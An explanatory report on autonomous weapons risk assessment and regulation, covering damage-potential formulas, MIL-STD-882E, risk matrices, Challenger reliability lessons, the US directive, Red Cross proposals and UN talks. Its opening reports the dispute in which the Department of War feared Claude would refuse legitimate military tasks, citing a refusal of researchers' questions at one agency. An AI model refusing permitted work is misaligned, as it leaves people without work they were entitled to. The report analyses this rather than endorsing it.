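On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. The department argued that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Both sides were therefore worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that a model would make mistakes when selecting targets, and the department feared that it would refuse a legitimate task.

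The department had limited evidence for its concern. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The second was the company's decision, and neither involved a model controlling a weapon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

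The courts disagreed about the exclusion. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the department acted unlawfully under one of the two laws and retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. It found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges considered whether the department's fears were reasonable and did not have to decide whether a frontier model could select targets safely.

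The department has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

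## How the factors combine in a risk assessment

A risk assessment has to combine the likelihood that a weapon will fail with the harm a failure can do. The likelihood is hard to estimate, but simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of the harm.

### Calculating damage potential

According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential (the harm it can do before a failure ends) depends on its inherent hazard, attack speed, ammunition and geographic reach, and on the time to corrective action. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

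Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one can illustrate how these quantities combine:

D = N × h × min(m, r × t, a)

D is the damage potential, N is the number of weapons that share a flaw, and h is the harm per wrong attack. Each weapon has ammunition for m attacks and makes r wrong attacks a minute until someone corrects it after t minutes. The number of wrong targets within its reach is a. "Min" means the smallest of the three numbers in the brackets. The formula uses the smallest because a weapon's wrong attacks end when it runs out of ammunition, when someone corrects it or when it has no wrong targets left within reach, whichever happens first.

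Suppose a supervised weapon makes four wrong attacks a minute and has ammunition for 20. If its operator takes a minute and a half to stop it, it makes six wrong attacks.

| Illustrative case | Attacks before correction (r × t) | Ammunition (m) | Wrong targets in reach (a) | Total wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon, stopped after 1.5 minutes | 6 | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| One weapon, stopped after 10 minutes | 40 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
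| One weapon that nobody can stop | No limit | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| The same weapon in a nearly empty desert | No limit | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Fifty weapons that nobody can stop | No limit | 20 | 100 each | 1,000 |

An operator who needs ten minutes to stop the weapon prevents no attacks, because it runs out of ammunition after five. Doubling the ammunition to allow 40 attacks changes nothing if someone stops the weapon after a minute and a half, but it doubles the damage if nobody can stop it.

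A semi-autonomous weapon does not fire while it waits for approval, so r × t does not apply to it. Its wrong attacks are the ones the operator approves before noticing the fault. That might be one attack if the operator is attentive, or all 20 if the operator approves everything.

The formula is crude because it treats every wrong attack as equally harmful, although the first missile fired at a foreign radar may start a war and the twentieth may add little. It also overcounts when several weapons search the same area, since they cannot all destroy the same target. And it leaves out harm that involves no attack. Scharre credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with comparing a weapon that ignores commands to a mad guard dog. Such a weapon can keep its own side out of an area even if it never fires.

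### Four weapons that hunt radars

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting software. If the software mistook a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar, all four would make the same mistake. Two of the weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, are real. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base, one with human approval of each target and one without.

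A HARM can hit the wrong object only if that object is in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active. A Harpy flies more than 30 times as long and searches a wide area, so it is more likely to come across something its software misidentifies. Each Harpy can still hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. Operators can stop launching more but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

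The drone that needs human approval can search as widely as a Harpy. When it finds a possible radar, it sends the target data to its operators and waits for approval before firing a missile similar to the HARM. The data could include a picture of the target and its surroundings. The drone that doesn't need approval keeps attacking until it runs out of missiles.

Suppose an army uses ten of each weapon and each drone carries four missiles, a number chosen for illustration. Suppose also that the software fails when there are many objects it could misread.

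| Weapon | Time in the air | Human decision about the target | Wrong attacks by ten weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | The operator fires at a known or likely radar | 1 if the operator sees the error before firing again, up to 10 in a salvo |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | The operator chooses only the area | Up to 10 |
| Drone with approval | 8 to 24 hours | A remote operator approves each target | 1 if the operator sees the error at once, up to 40 if not |
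| Drone without approval | 8 to 24 hours | The operator chooses only the area | Up to 40 |

Human approval therefore limits the damage only if the operators learn the result of one attack before they authorise the next. Ten HARMs fired together could all go wrong, just as ten Harpies could. This is less likely with HARMs, because there would have to be something misleading near each radar the operators chose.

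Before launch, the operator of a HARM can consider whether a particular radar stands next to a block of flats, but someone launching a Harpy, or a drone that attacks without human approval, has to judge the likely harm across a whole region. Drones raise a further problem because an army might send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting has begun, whereas launching a Harpy already amounts to a decision to use force.

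Long flights increase the probability of a wrong attack as well as its consequences. Suppose the seeker misreads something once in every 100 hours of searching, on average. That would happen on about 1 in 1,300 HARM flights, 1 in 40 Harpy flights and 1 in 5 24-hour drone flights. The seeker is equally good in all three cases, so a test of the seeker alone would not show the difference.

### When a whole fleet shares a flaw

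N is often the largest number in the formula, because one flaw can cause a common-mode failure in every copy of a weapon that runs the same software. Scharre contrasts this with human error, which varies from person to person. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 human crews meet the same confusing situation and each has an independent 2% chance of attacking the wrong target. They will make about 20 wrong attacks, and almost never more than 40. Now replace them with 1,000 identical machines that have a 1% chance of sharing a flaw that this situation triggers. The machines make ten wrong attacks on average, half as many as the crews, but they have a 99% chance of making none and a 1% chance of making 1,000.

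An average hides that last case. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, though tragic, did not change the course of the war, as Scharre notes, but hundreds of mistaken attacks on friendly forces in one night might.

Real people and machines are somewhat less extreme than this example. Human errors can have a common cause, such as training. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, so many would probably have accepted the same false warning. Copies of a program fail together only if they meet the same trigger, so a drone over snow may work well while an identical one over sand does not.

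Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of failures that have a common cause. Suppose each of 50 weapons has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a mission, would make 20 wrong attacks if it failed, and has a beta factor of 10%. The fleet then fails together about once in 100,000 missions. These joint failures account for a tenth of the expected wrong attacks, but for practically every case in which the fleet makes 1,000 wrong attacks.

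The timing of launches also affects the risk. If an army launches its 50 weapons over several weeks, it may see the first failure in time to ground the rest. It loses that chance if it launches them all on the same night, and an enemy who has found a flaw can wait until then to exploit it.

A single cause can also change several terms of the formula at once. Fifty supervised weapons that share a flaw make 300 wrong attacks if their operators stop each one after a minute and a half. If an enemy causes the failure by hacking the weapons and locks the operators out, the number rises to 1,000. Scharre considers this a particular danger for weapons that people supervise remotely.

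### The American safety standard

Engineers were assessing the risks of dangerous machines long before machines could select targets. The US Department of Defense sets out its method in *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, divides the standard's process into eight elements, including identifying hazards, reducing the risks and formally accepting any that remain.

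For most hazards, an assessor chooses a severity category and a probability level, and a matrix converts the pair into a level of risk. Software needs a different approach because it is usually written for one application, so assessors cannot estimate its reliability from the records of thousands of identical parts, as they can for a pump. The standard's solution, quoted in a tutorial from NDIA, an American defence industry association, is to consider how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has over the hardware.

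According to LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, the assessor places the software in one of five control categories and one of four severity categories. Together these give a criticality index, which determines the minimum checks the developers must carry out. The top control category is for software that operates dangerous hardware when nobody can detect a fault and intervene in time. The drone without human approval would belong in that category, and the drone with approval would belong in a lower one.

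This method accounts for the hazard and, roughly, the time to corrective action. It also does not require an estimate of the probability that software will fail, which is sensible because such estimates are often worthless guesses.

The standard's main weakness for weapons is that its top severity category is too broad. That category, "catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill one or more people or cost at least $10 million, so almost every weapon belongs in it. A flaw that could kill one person receives the same severity as a flaw across 50 weapons that could kill 2,000, so the number of weapons and their ammunition do not affect the assessment. The standard also deals with accidents and leaves hacking largely to separate security reviews.

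The standard is still in use. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, assessors must include the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 version as current. Slides published by NDIA show that in 2024 a working group was considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with others.

Much of the risk assessment happens before the weapon exists. In the American process described by Hall (2017) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, the organisation that wants a new weapon must first judge whether its risks are unacceptable compared with its benefits. An initial safety assessment must then be complete before full engineering development begins, and the results later inform rules of engagement and the tasks that commanders assign. Early reviewers can examine the design, but they cannot know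 where a commander will send the weapon ten years later.

### Applying a risk matrix to two weapons

Blanchard and colleagues' scheme accounts better for where a weapon is used, because it separates the hazard of the weapon from the exposure and vulnerability of people nearby. Its fourth element, "response", covers anything that reduces the risk, including remote off switches, liability laws and outside audits. The four elements also affect one another. For instance, jamming can both disable the off switch and make the weapon stray towards a town.

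Two weapons illustrate how the scheme works. One is a gun like the Phalanx, which defends a ship at sea under the crew's supervision. The other is Scharre's radar-hunting drone, flying over an inhabited coast and able to attack without human approval.

| | Supervised gun on a ship | Drone without approval over a coast |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Short range, fires at fast objects approaching the ship | Several missiles, searches for up to 24 hours |
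| Exposure | Friendly aircraft and nearby ships | Towns, friendly units, civilian radars at airports |
| Vulnerability | A pilot whose identification equipment has failed | Residents who cannot leave, a hospital with one power line |
| Response | The crew can stop the gun or cut its power | A geographic limit and a timer, but no recall |

The assessor then places each risk in a matrix with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the gun will cause "serious" harm by hitting something friendly during a deployment, and a 5% chance that the drone will cause "major" harm by hitting a wrong target. The gun's risk is then "negligible" in the matrix, and the drone's is "low".

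These results are hard to accept. Both weapons are in the lowest likelihood band, which runs from 0 to 20%, so a drone with a 19% chance of causing major harm would also count as low-risk. Blanchard and colleagues offer the bands only as an example and call the matrix an initial framework. Still, bands of equal width cannot distinguish a 1 in 10 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, a difference that matters a great deal for weapons. MIL-STD-882E's suggested probability levels mostly differ by factors of ten or more. On that scale, both weapons would be at the highest risk level, because both could kill someone and a 1% chance is not rare.

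Blanchard and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the assessor also rates the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, and treats a poorly supported probability as if it were higher. Navies have decades of experience with guns like the Phalanx, including accidents. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy chaff released by the battleship USS Missouri, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody has comparable experience with the drone. If the assessor raises the drone's probability by one band because the knowledge is weak, its risk changes from "low" to "high", while the gun's stays "negligible".

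The final ranking is reasonable, but most of the difference comes from an adjustment whose size is arbitrary. Nothing in the method explains why weak knowledge raises the drone by one band rather than two.

Blanchard and colleagues then ask how much risk a community should tolerate, which MIL-STD-882E leaves to the officials who accept the risk. They adapt a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

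W = (I × w₁) / (C × w₂)

I measures how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and C measures how important the military purpose is in that situation. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the community values the principle and the purpose in general. A higher result is a reason to protect the principle and restrict the weapon.

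Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers, but a hypothetical scale of 1, 2 and 4 shows how the formula works. With equal weights, W is 0.25 if the gun interferes slightly (1) and saving the ship is very important (4). W is 2 if the drone interferes seriously (4) for a moderately important purpose (2). Two countries could easily choose different numbers and reach opposite conclusions. The formula is useful because countries that apply it must state what they expect to gain from the weapon, so others can dispute those claims.

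### A list of 565 questions

A third method uses a list of questions instead of calculations. In the CNA report *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 possible sources of risk from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They wrote each as a question and sorted the questions into 13 groups. One group concerns whether the test conditions were similar enough to the conditions of use. Another concerns whether a mission will last so long, or cover so much ground, that the earlier risk assessment no longer holds.

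Procurement officials can turn the questions into contract requirements that a tester can check, and commanders can use them as a checklist before a mission. The list's main strength is its breadth. A formula includes only the factors its author thought of, and an assessor working from a matrix may never consider, for example, whether anyone is legally accountable for the weapon at every moment.

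The answers to the 565 questions cannot simply be added up to give a level of risk. A drone might do well on every question except whether anyone can recall it, and that answer could matter more than all the others. At one minute per question, the list also takes more than nine hours to complete, so a commander in the field would need a much shorter version, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

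The methods work best at different stages, and none of them supplies a trustworthy probability. The questions help find hazards, and the software control categories help decide how thoroughly developers must check the code. A calculation of damage potential then shows how bad a failure could become.

### Why the probabilities are weak

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

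Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. An independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman preferred to start from the record of past failures. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that there would be at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a new surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the problems engineers already knew about. For solid-fuel rockets of all kinds, 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, and he doubted that a failure rate of even 1 in 1,000 was possible with the technology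 of the time.

Later flights supported the engineers' estimate. The shuttles flew 135 missions before they retired in 2011, and two, or about 1 in 68, ended in disaster. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the probability would have been about one in a million.

Part of the problem was how NASA treated near-failures. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when it was cut through its full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion meant something was happening that nobody understood, and surviving it once, like surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, was no reason to expect the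 next flight to be safe.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. Nobody died when Patriot batteries "fired" on friendly aircraft in exercises before 2003, but the exercises were evidence of a high failure rate. Near-misses are often the best evidence about accidents too rare to count. Scharre cites the think tank Chatham House, which counted 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. In 1980, for example, a faulty computer chip led American commanders to report that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Even if the safeguards worked every time, an estimate of the risk based only on the absence of a nuclear war would ignore these incidents.

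Scharre draws three lessons from Feynman's figures. First, no simple formula gives the probability of an accident in a complex system. Second, people who rarely deal with very small probabilities may not grasp what the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 means in practice. Third, an organisation's structure influences the estimates its members give. NASA's engineers may have known more than its managers, but in that case the organisation had failed to pass their knowledge upwards. Military programmes face similar pressures. Officials who ran American weapon programmes told government auditors that their systems were secure even though testers had broken into them.

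The expected number of wrong attacks is the probability of failure multiplied by the number of wrong attacks a failure would cause. For the 50 weapons that could make 1,000 wrong attacks, a probability of 1 in 100 gives an average of ten per deployment, and 1 in 100,000 gives 0.01. Because these results differ by a factor of 1,000, refining the other estimates in the assessment would matter little by comparison.

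Several terms of the damage formula are much easier to establish. An army knows how many weapons it is launching, how much ammunition they carry and how long they can fly. It may not know how many people a wrong attack would kill, but it knows that 50 weapons with 20 rounds each can make at most 1,000 attacks. A commander who distrusts the stated probability can therefore still ask whether the worst case would be tolerable.

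### Are people any better?

Human soldiers also attack the wrong targets, and some commit atrocities. Ronald Arkin expects robots to reduce civilian casualties. He argues that they feel no anger and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. His earlier work drew on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about 10% admitted to mistreating them.

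In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law, makes the fullest recent case for machines over human soldiers. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Decades of psychological research show how bias, stress, anger and fatigue distort judgement, especially in danger. Heller accepts that compassion sometimes restrains soldiers, but thinks negative emotions do far more harm than compassion does good. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do.

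Heller is right to compare machines with humans. An assessment that counts every machine error but assumes that humans would make none is worthless, and the soldiers in Kunar and Uruzgan made the kinds of error he describes. His forecast is weaker, because evidence that people judge badly does not show when, or in which tasks, software will judge better. He also accepts the objection that democracies may find it easier to start wars that kill fewer people, so weapons that reduce the harm in each war could lead to more wars.

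Heller also argues that autonomous weapons do not really decide whom to kill, because they carry out targeting rules that people wrote earlier. If so, every copy of the weapon in a fleet applies the same group's decision, whether it is good or mistaken.

Autonomous weapons could also make deliberate crimes either less or more likely. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred unarmed villagers, which a machine would not have done out of anger or revenge. But some of the soldiers refused to take part, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had the villagers flown to safety. A commander who wants a massacre needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. Software would carry out the order unless its designers had built in a restriction that the commander could not remove. A calculation of damage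 potential covers only failures, so it includes none of these effects.

Much of the disagreement about accidents depends on how many weapons are in use. Arkin and Heller are mainly concerned with how often a soldier or a machine makes a wrong attack, while Scharre is mainly concerned with how many wrong attacks can happen at once. If a ship has one gun, and its software makes half as many mistakes as a human crew with no more harm from each, the software is safer. If 1,000 copies were in use on the same day, the software would still make fewer mistakes on average, but they could all happen at once.

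## Rules that limit each risk factor

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, as to any weapon, and older treaties restrict particular devices such as mines. The best-known national rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which binds only the American military. The International Committee of the Red Cross published the most influential proposals for international rules in May 2021. States have discussed a common text at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years.

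### Is the American directive still in force?

The latest known version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits. The new version requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, instead of requiring testing to "ensure" that they do. Under it, developers should also minimise the consequences of failures as well as their probability, the same division of risk that Scharre uses.

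The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. In mid-August the department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text with no amendments. There appears to be no public report of a replacement since the deadline passed.

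The memorandum leaves unclear what the new version will contain. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that an earlier order, which required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, had already implied that the department would reassess its restraints.

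The 2023 text does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that recommends targets to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definition so that software that combines sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right.

### Limits on targets, places and payload

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban any target, place or payload outright.

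The main exemption from the senior review is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. It covers a Phalanx gun that shoots at missiles, but not a weapon that selects people as targets. The directive therefore treats attacks on people as more hazardous, as Scharre does, although it still allows them.

A weapon also needs a new review if its targets or intended environment differ substantially from those the officials approved. For example, a drone approved for the open sea would need a new review before the department could send it over a city. But the department judges which differences are substantial.

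The Red Cross would go much further. It recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. It would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to situations such as those where no civilians are present. A lorry or a bridge can become a lawful target when an army uses it, but a sensor can rarely detect how a lorry is being used, so the Red Cross would leave such objects to human judgement.

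Either limit would have ruled out the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The scope of the ban on attacking people is less certain, because vehicles usually have people in them. If the ban covers only weapons whose target profile describes a person, a drone that targets military trucks remains legal and can still kill the passengers of a civilian truck it misidentifies.

Payload gets the least attention, and neither the directive nor the Red Cross sets a maximum warhead size. But the directive requires safety features that match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a drone with large bombs should have stronger safeguards than one with a small charge. Some treaties restrict certain payloads regardless of how a weapon selects its targets. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small bombs, but the United States, Russia and Israel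 have not joined it.

### Limits on duration, and requirements to supervise

Under the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum, so a drone that searches for 24 hours complies if its commander intended it to search that long.

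Other provisions require controls that a trained operator can easily understand, that show the system's status, and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address noticing, diagnosis and command, three of the steps that make up the time to corrective action. They do not guarantee that correction will come before the weapon does harm.

The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not require supervision during an attack either. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area and the target category before launch. A weapon like the Harpy, which may be impossible to recall, could therefore pass the senior review.

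American doctrine may be moving towards less human control before each attack. According to NDTV, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that people initiate actions today, and envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a change from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

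The Red Cross recommends limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and at what scale. It also recommends that people supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. A strict reading of the supervision measure would exclude Russia's later V2U drones, which had no link to an operator. However, the Red Cross presents these measures as a combination, so states might accept a short time limit in place of a radio link.

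An existing rule on mines shows how precise a time limit can be. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states are discussing autonomous weapons, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable most of the rest, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

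A similar rule could require a loitering munition to disarm itself 30 minutes after launch. Jamming would not prevent this, because the weapon would not need to receive an order. But the rule would make a munition like the Harpy less useful, since much of its value comes from being able to wait more than two hours for an enemy to switch on a radar.

### Testing rules for complex weapons

The directive requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. Developers must test changes made after the initial operational tests, and officials must monitor whether a new design or environment calls for more testing. Retesting matters because a software update can make earlier test results out of date, as with Patriot.

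Under the directive, an under secretary oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it sets no thresholds, so "sufficient confidence" could allow almost any failure rate. A hundred trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that a weapon fails less than about 3% of the time. Showing a much lower rate takes many thousands of trials, and a programme office under pressure to deliver has good reason to settle for fewer.

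A supervised Patriot battery defending a base against missiles also appears to qualify for the exemption from senior review, even though Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The testing requirements still apply to exempt weapons. But the exemption is based on the assumption that supervised defensive weapons are familiar enough to need less attention from senior officials, and Patriot's record is a reason to doubt that.

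In September 2026 Hegseth shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon.

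This is reasonable up to a point, because a base without defences is also in danger, and two services gain little by repeating an identical review. The risk is that a service will misjudge what counts as a material change. An updated recogniser or a move to a base near a civilian airport might look minor, but the service may be unable to confirm that without the test it wants to skip.

None of these rules limits complexity itself. They do not restrict how many suppliers' programs a weapon may combine, or how many copies with the same software an army may launch at once. The Red Cross's proposed limit on scale could be used to restrict the number of copies, but it does not specify a maximum.

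### Security rules

The Department of Defense requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering to match the harm that intruders could do, and it requires weapons that use AI to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Tests must include adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The testing requirement is the most useful of these because it also covers behavioural hacking.

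A weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. In Ukraine, countermeasures can change that much within weeks. If officials applied the rule literally there, a weapon might spend more time under review than in use. But if they decided that most changes were not substantial, the rule would seldom lead to a new review.

The June memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The part about companies responds to the department's fear that a supplier might withdraw its model during a war, but it could discourage suppliers from building in restrictions that stop a model from attacking when it is unreliable.

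Armies need outside pressure least on security, since no commander wants an enemy to take over the army's own weapons. But auditors found American weapon contracts with late or vague cybersecurity requirements, which suggests that self-interest is not enough when deadlines are close. The Red Cross's 2021 recommendations contain no separate rule on hacking. Neither the recommendations nor the directive covers the risk that two sides' automated weapons trigger each other.

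### A ban on unpredictable weapons

The American directive requires the technology and data behind a weapon to be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them. Under its AI principles, every AI system must also have well-defined uses, and developers must test it within those uses throughout its life. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific protocols for testing AI. This is broadly right, although the directive makes the department's chief AI officer responsible for issuing guidance on such tests. The June memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing military AI.

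The Red Cross proposes a ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents anyone from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. Because the ban concerns effects rather than the type of software, it could cover a very simple device, such as an anti-personnel mine. The mine's trigger is entirely predictable, but the person who lays it cannot predict whether a soldier or a child will step on it.

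Critics object that predictability is a matter of degree. Artillery shells scatter, and the user of any autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. A strict reading of the proposal would ban all autonomous weapons, and a loose one would ban none, since a manufacturer can always claim that its tests were sufficient. Learned recognisers also have no obvious point at which they become unpredictable. In Shaya's radar experiment, average accuracy declined gradually as the viewing angle moved away from those in the training data.

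The objection is correct but is not a reason to reject the proposal. The law of war already depends on matters of degree. It forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and no treaty gives a figure for "excessive". Some cases are also clear. A weapon that keeps learning after testers have approved it, or that operates in conditions where nobody has tested it, would fail any serious standard of predictability.

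States could make the rule more precise by tying it to evidence. Suppose they agreed that users must show with 95% confidence that a weapon picks the wrong target in fewer than 1% of attacks. A drone that had completed 300 trials over open farmland without an error would just meet this standard, so it would be legal to use there but not in a town where nobody had tested it. States would still have to agree on the 1%, and the evidence would lose much of its value once an enemy started looking for ways to deceive the drone.

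### The negotiations in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference in December 2021 failed to agree on limits for autonomous weapons and sent the subject back to an expert group, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

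In its 2023 report, the expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group has since worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as talks continue. The 2025 drafts kept these limits and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 states agreed on basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India.

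The next review conference took place in Geneva in November 2026. Before it began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Their proposal failed. After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

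About 100 states want binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them at the conference, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled. In 2021 the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text clarifying what existing law requires. According to Stern, Russia does not want to limit its options in advance.

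In 2018 China supported a ban, but only on weapons that are impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few weapons could meet all three conditions. A drone that often hit the wrong target would remain legal if it had a working off switch and its target-recognition software did not keep learning. India voted in 2023 against the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

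Support looks broader in the General Assembly, where 163 states in October 2026 backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The word "instrument" may explain part of the difference, because it can mean either a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

If the consensus rule keeps blocking a treaty, willing states could negotiate one elsewhere. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the conference, mentions observers and former military officers who want states to prepare for that option. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines this way. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind states that stayed out, and members could leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to withdraw from the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

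### Could outsiders check compliance?

Outsiders can check rules about a weapon's visible features more easily than rules about its software or its users.

| Type of rule | What outsiders might observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets and places | What the weapon hit, and its target list if a readable computer survives | Whether the other copies run the same software |
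| Payload | The size of the warhead, from wreckage or inspection | Warheads that an army could fit later |
| Maximum duration | Flight times, and self-destruct devices in sampled weapons | Software settings changed after inspection |
| Human supervision | Whether the weapon has an antenna or a cable | Whether anyone was watching and had time to act |
| Testing | Some large live trials | Simulations, results and failures |
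| Security | Weaknesses that an enemy has publicly exploited | Flaws that nobody has revealed |
| Predictable effects | Repeated mistakes in use | What the developers knew before launch |

Inspectors can check the mine rule by sampling. If they activated 29 mines and all of them destroyed themselves in time, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the stock would fail to do so. Confirming the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the same way would take about 3,000 mines. Sampling works because a mine's mechanism stays the same after the inspectors leave, whereas an army could replace a drone's software the next day.

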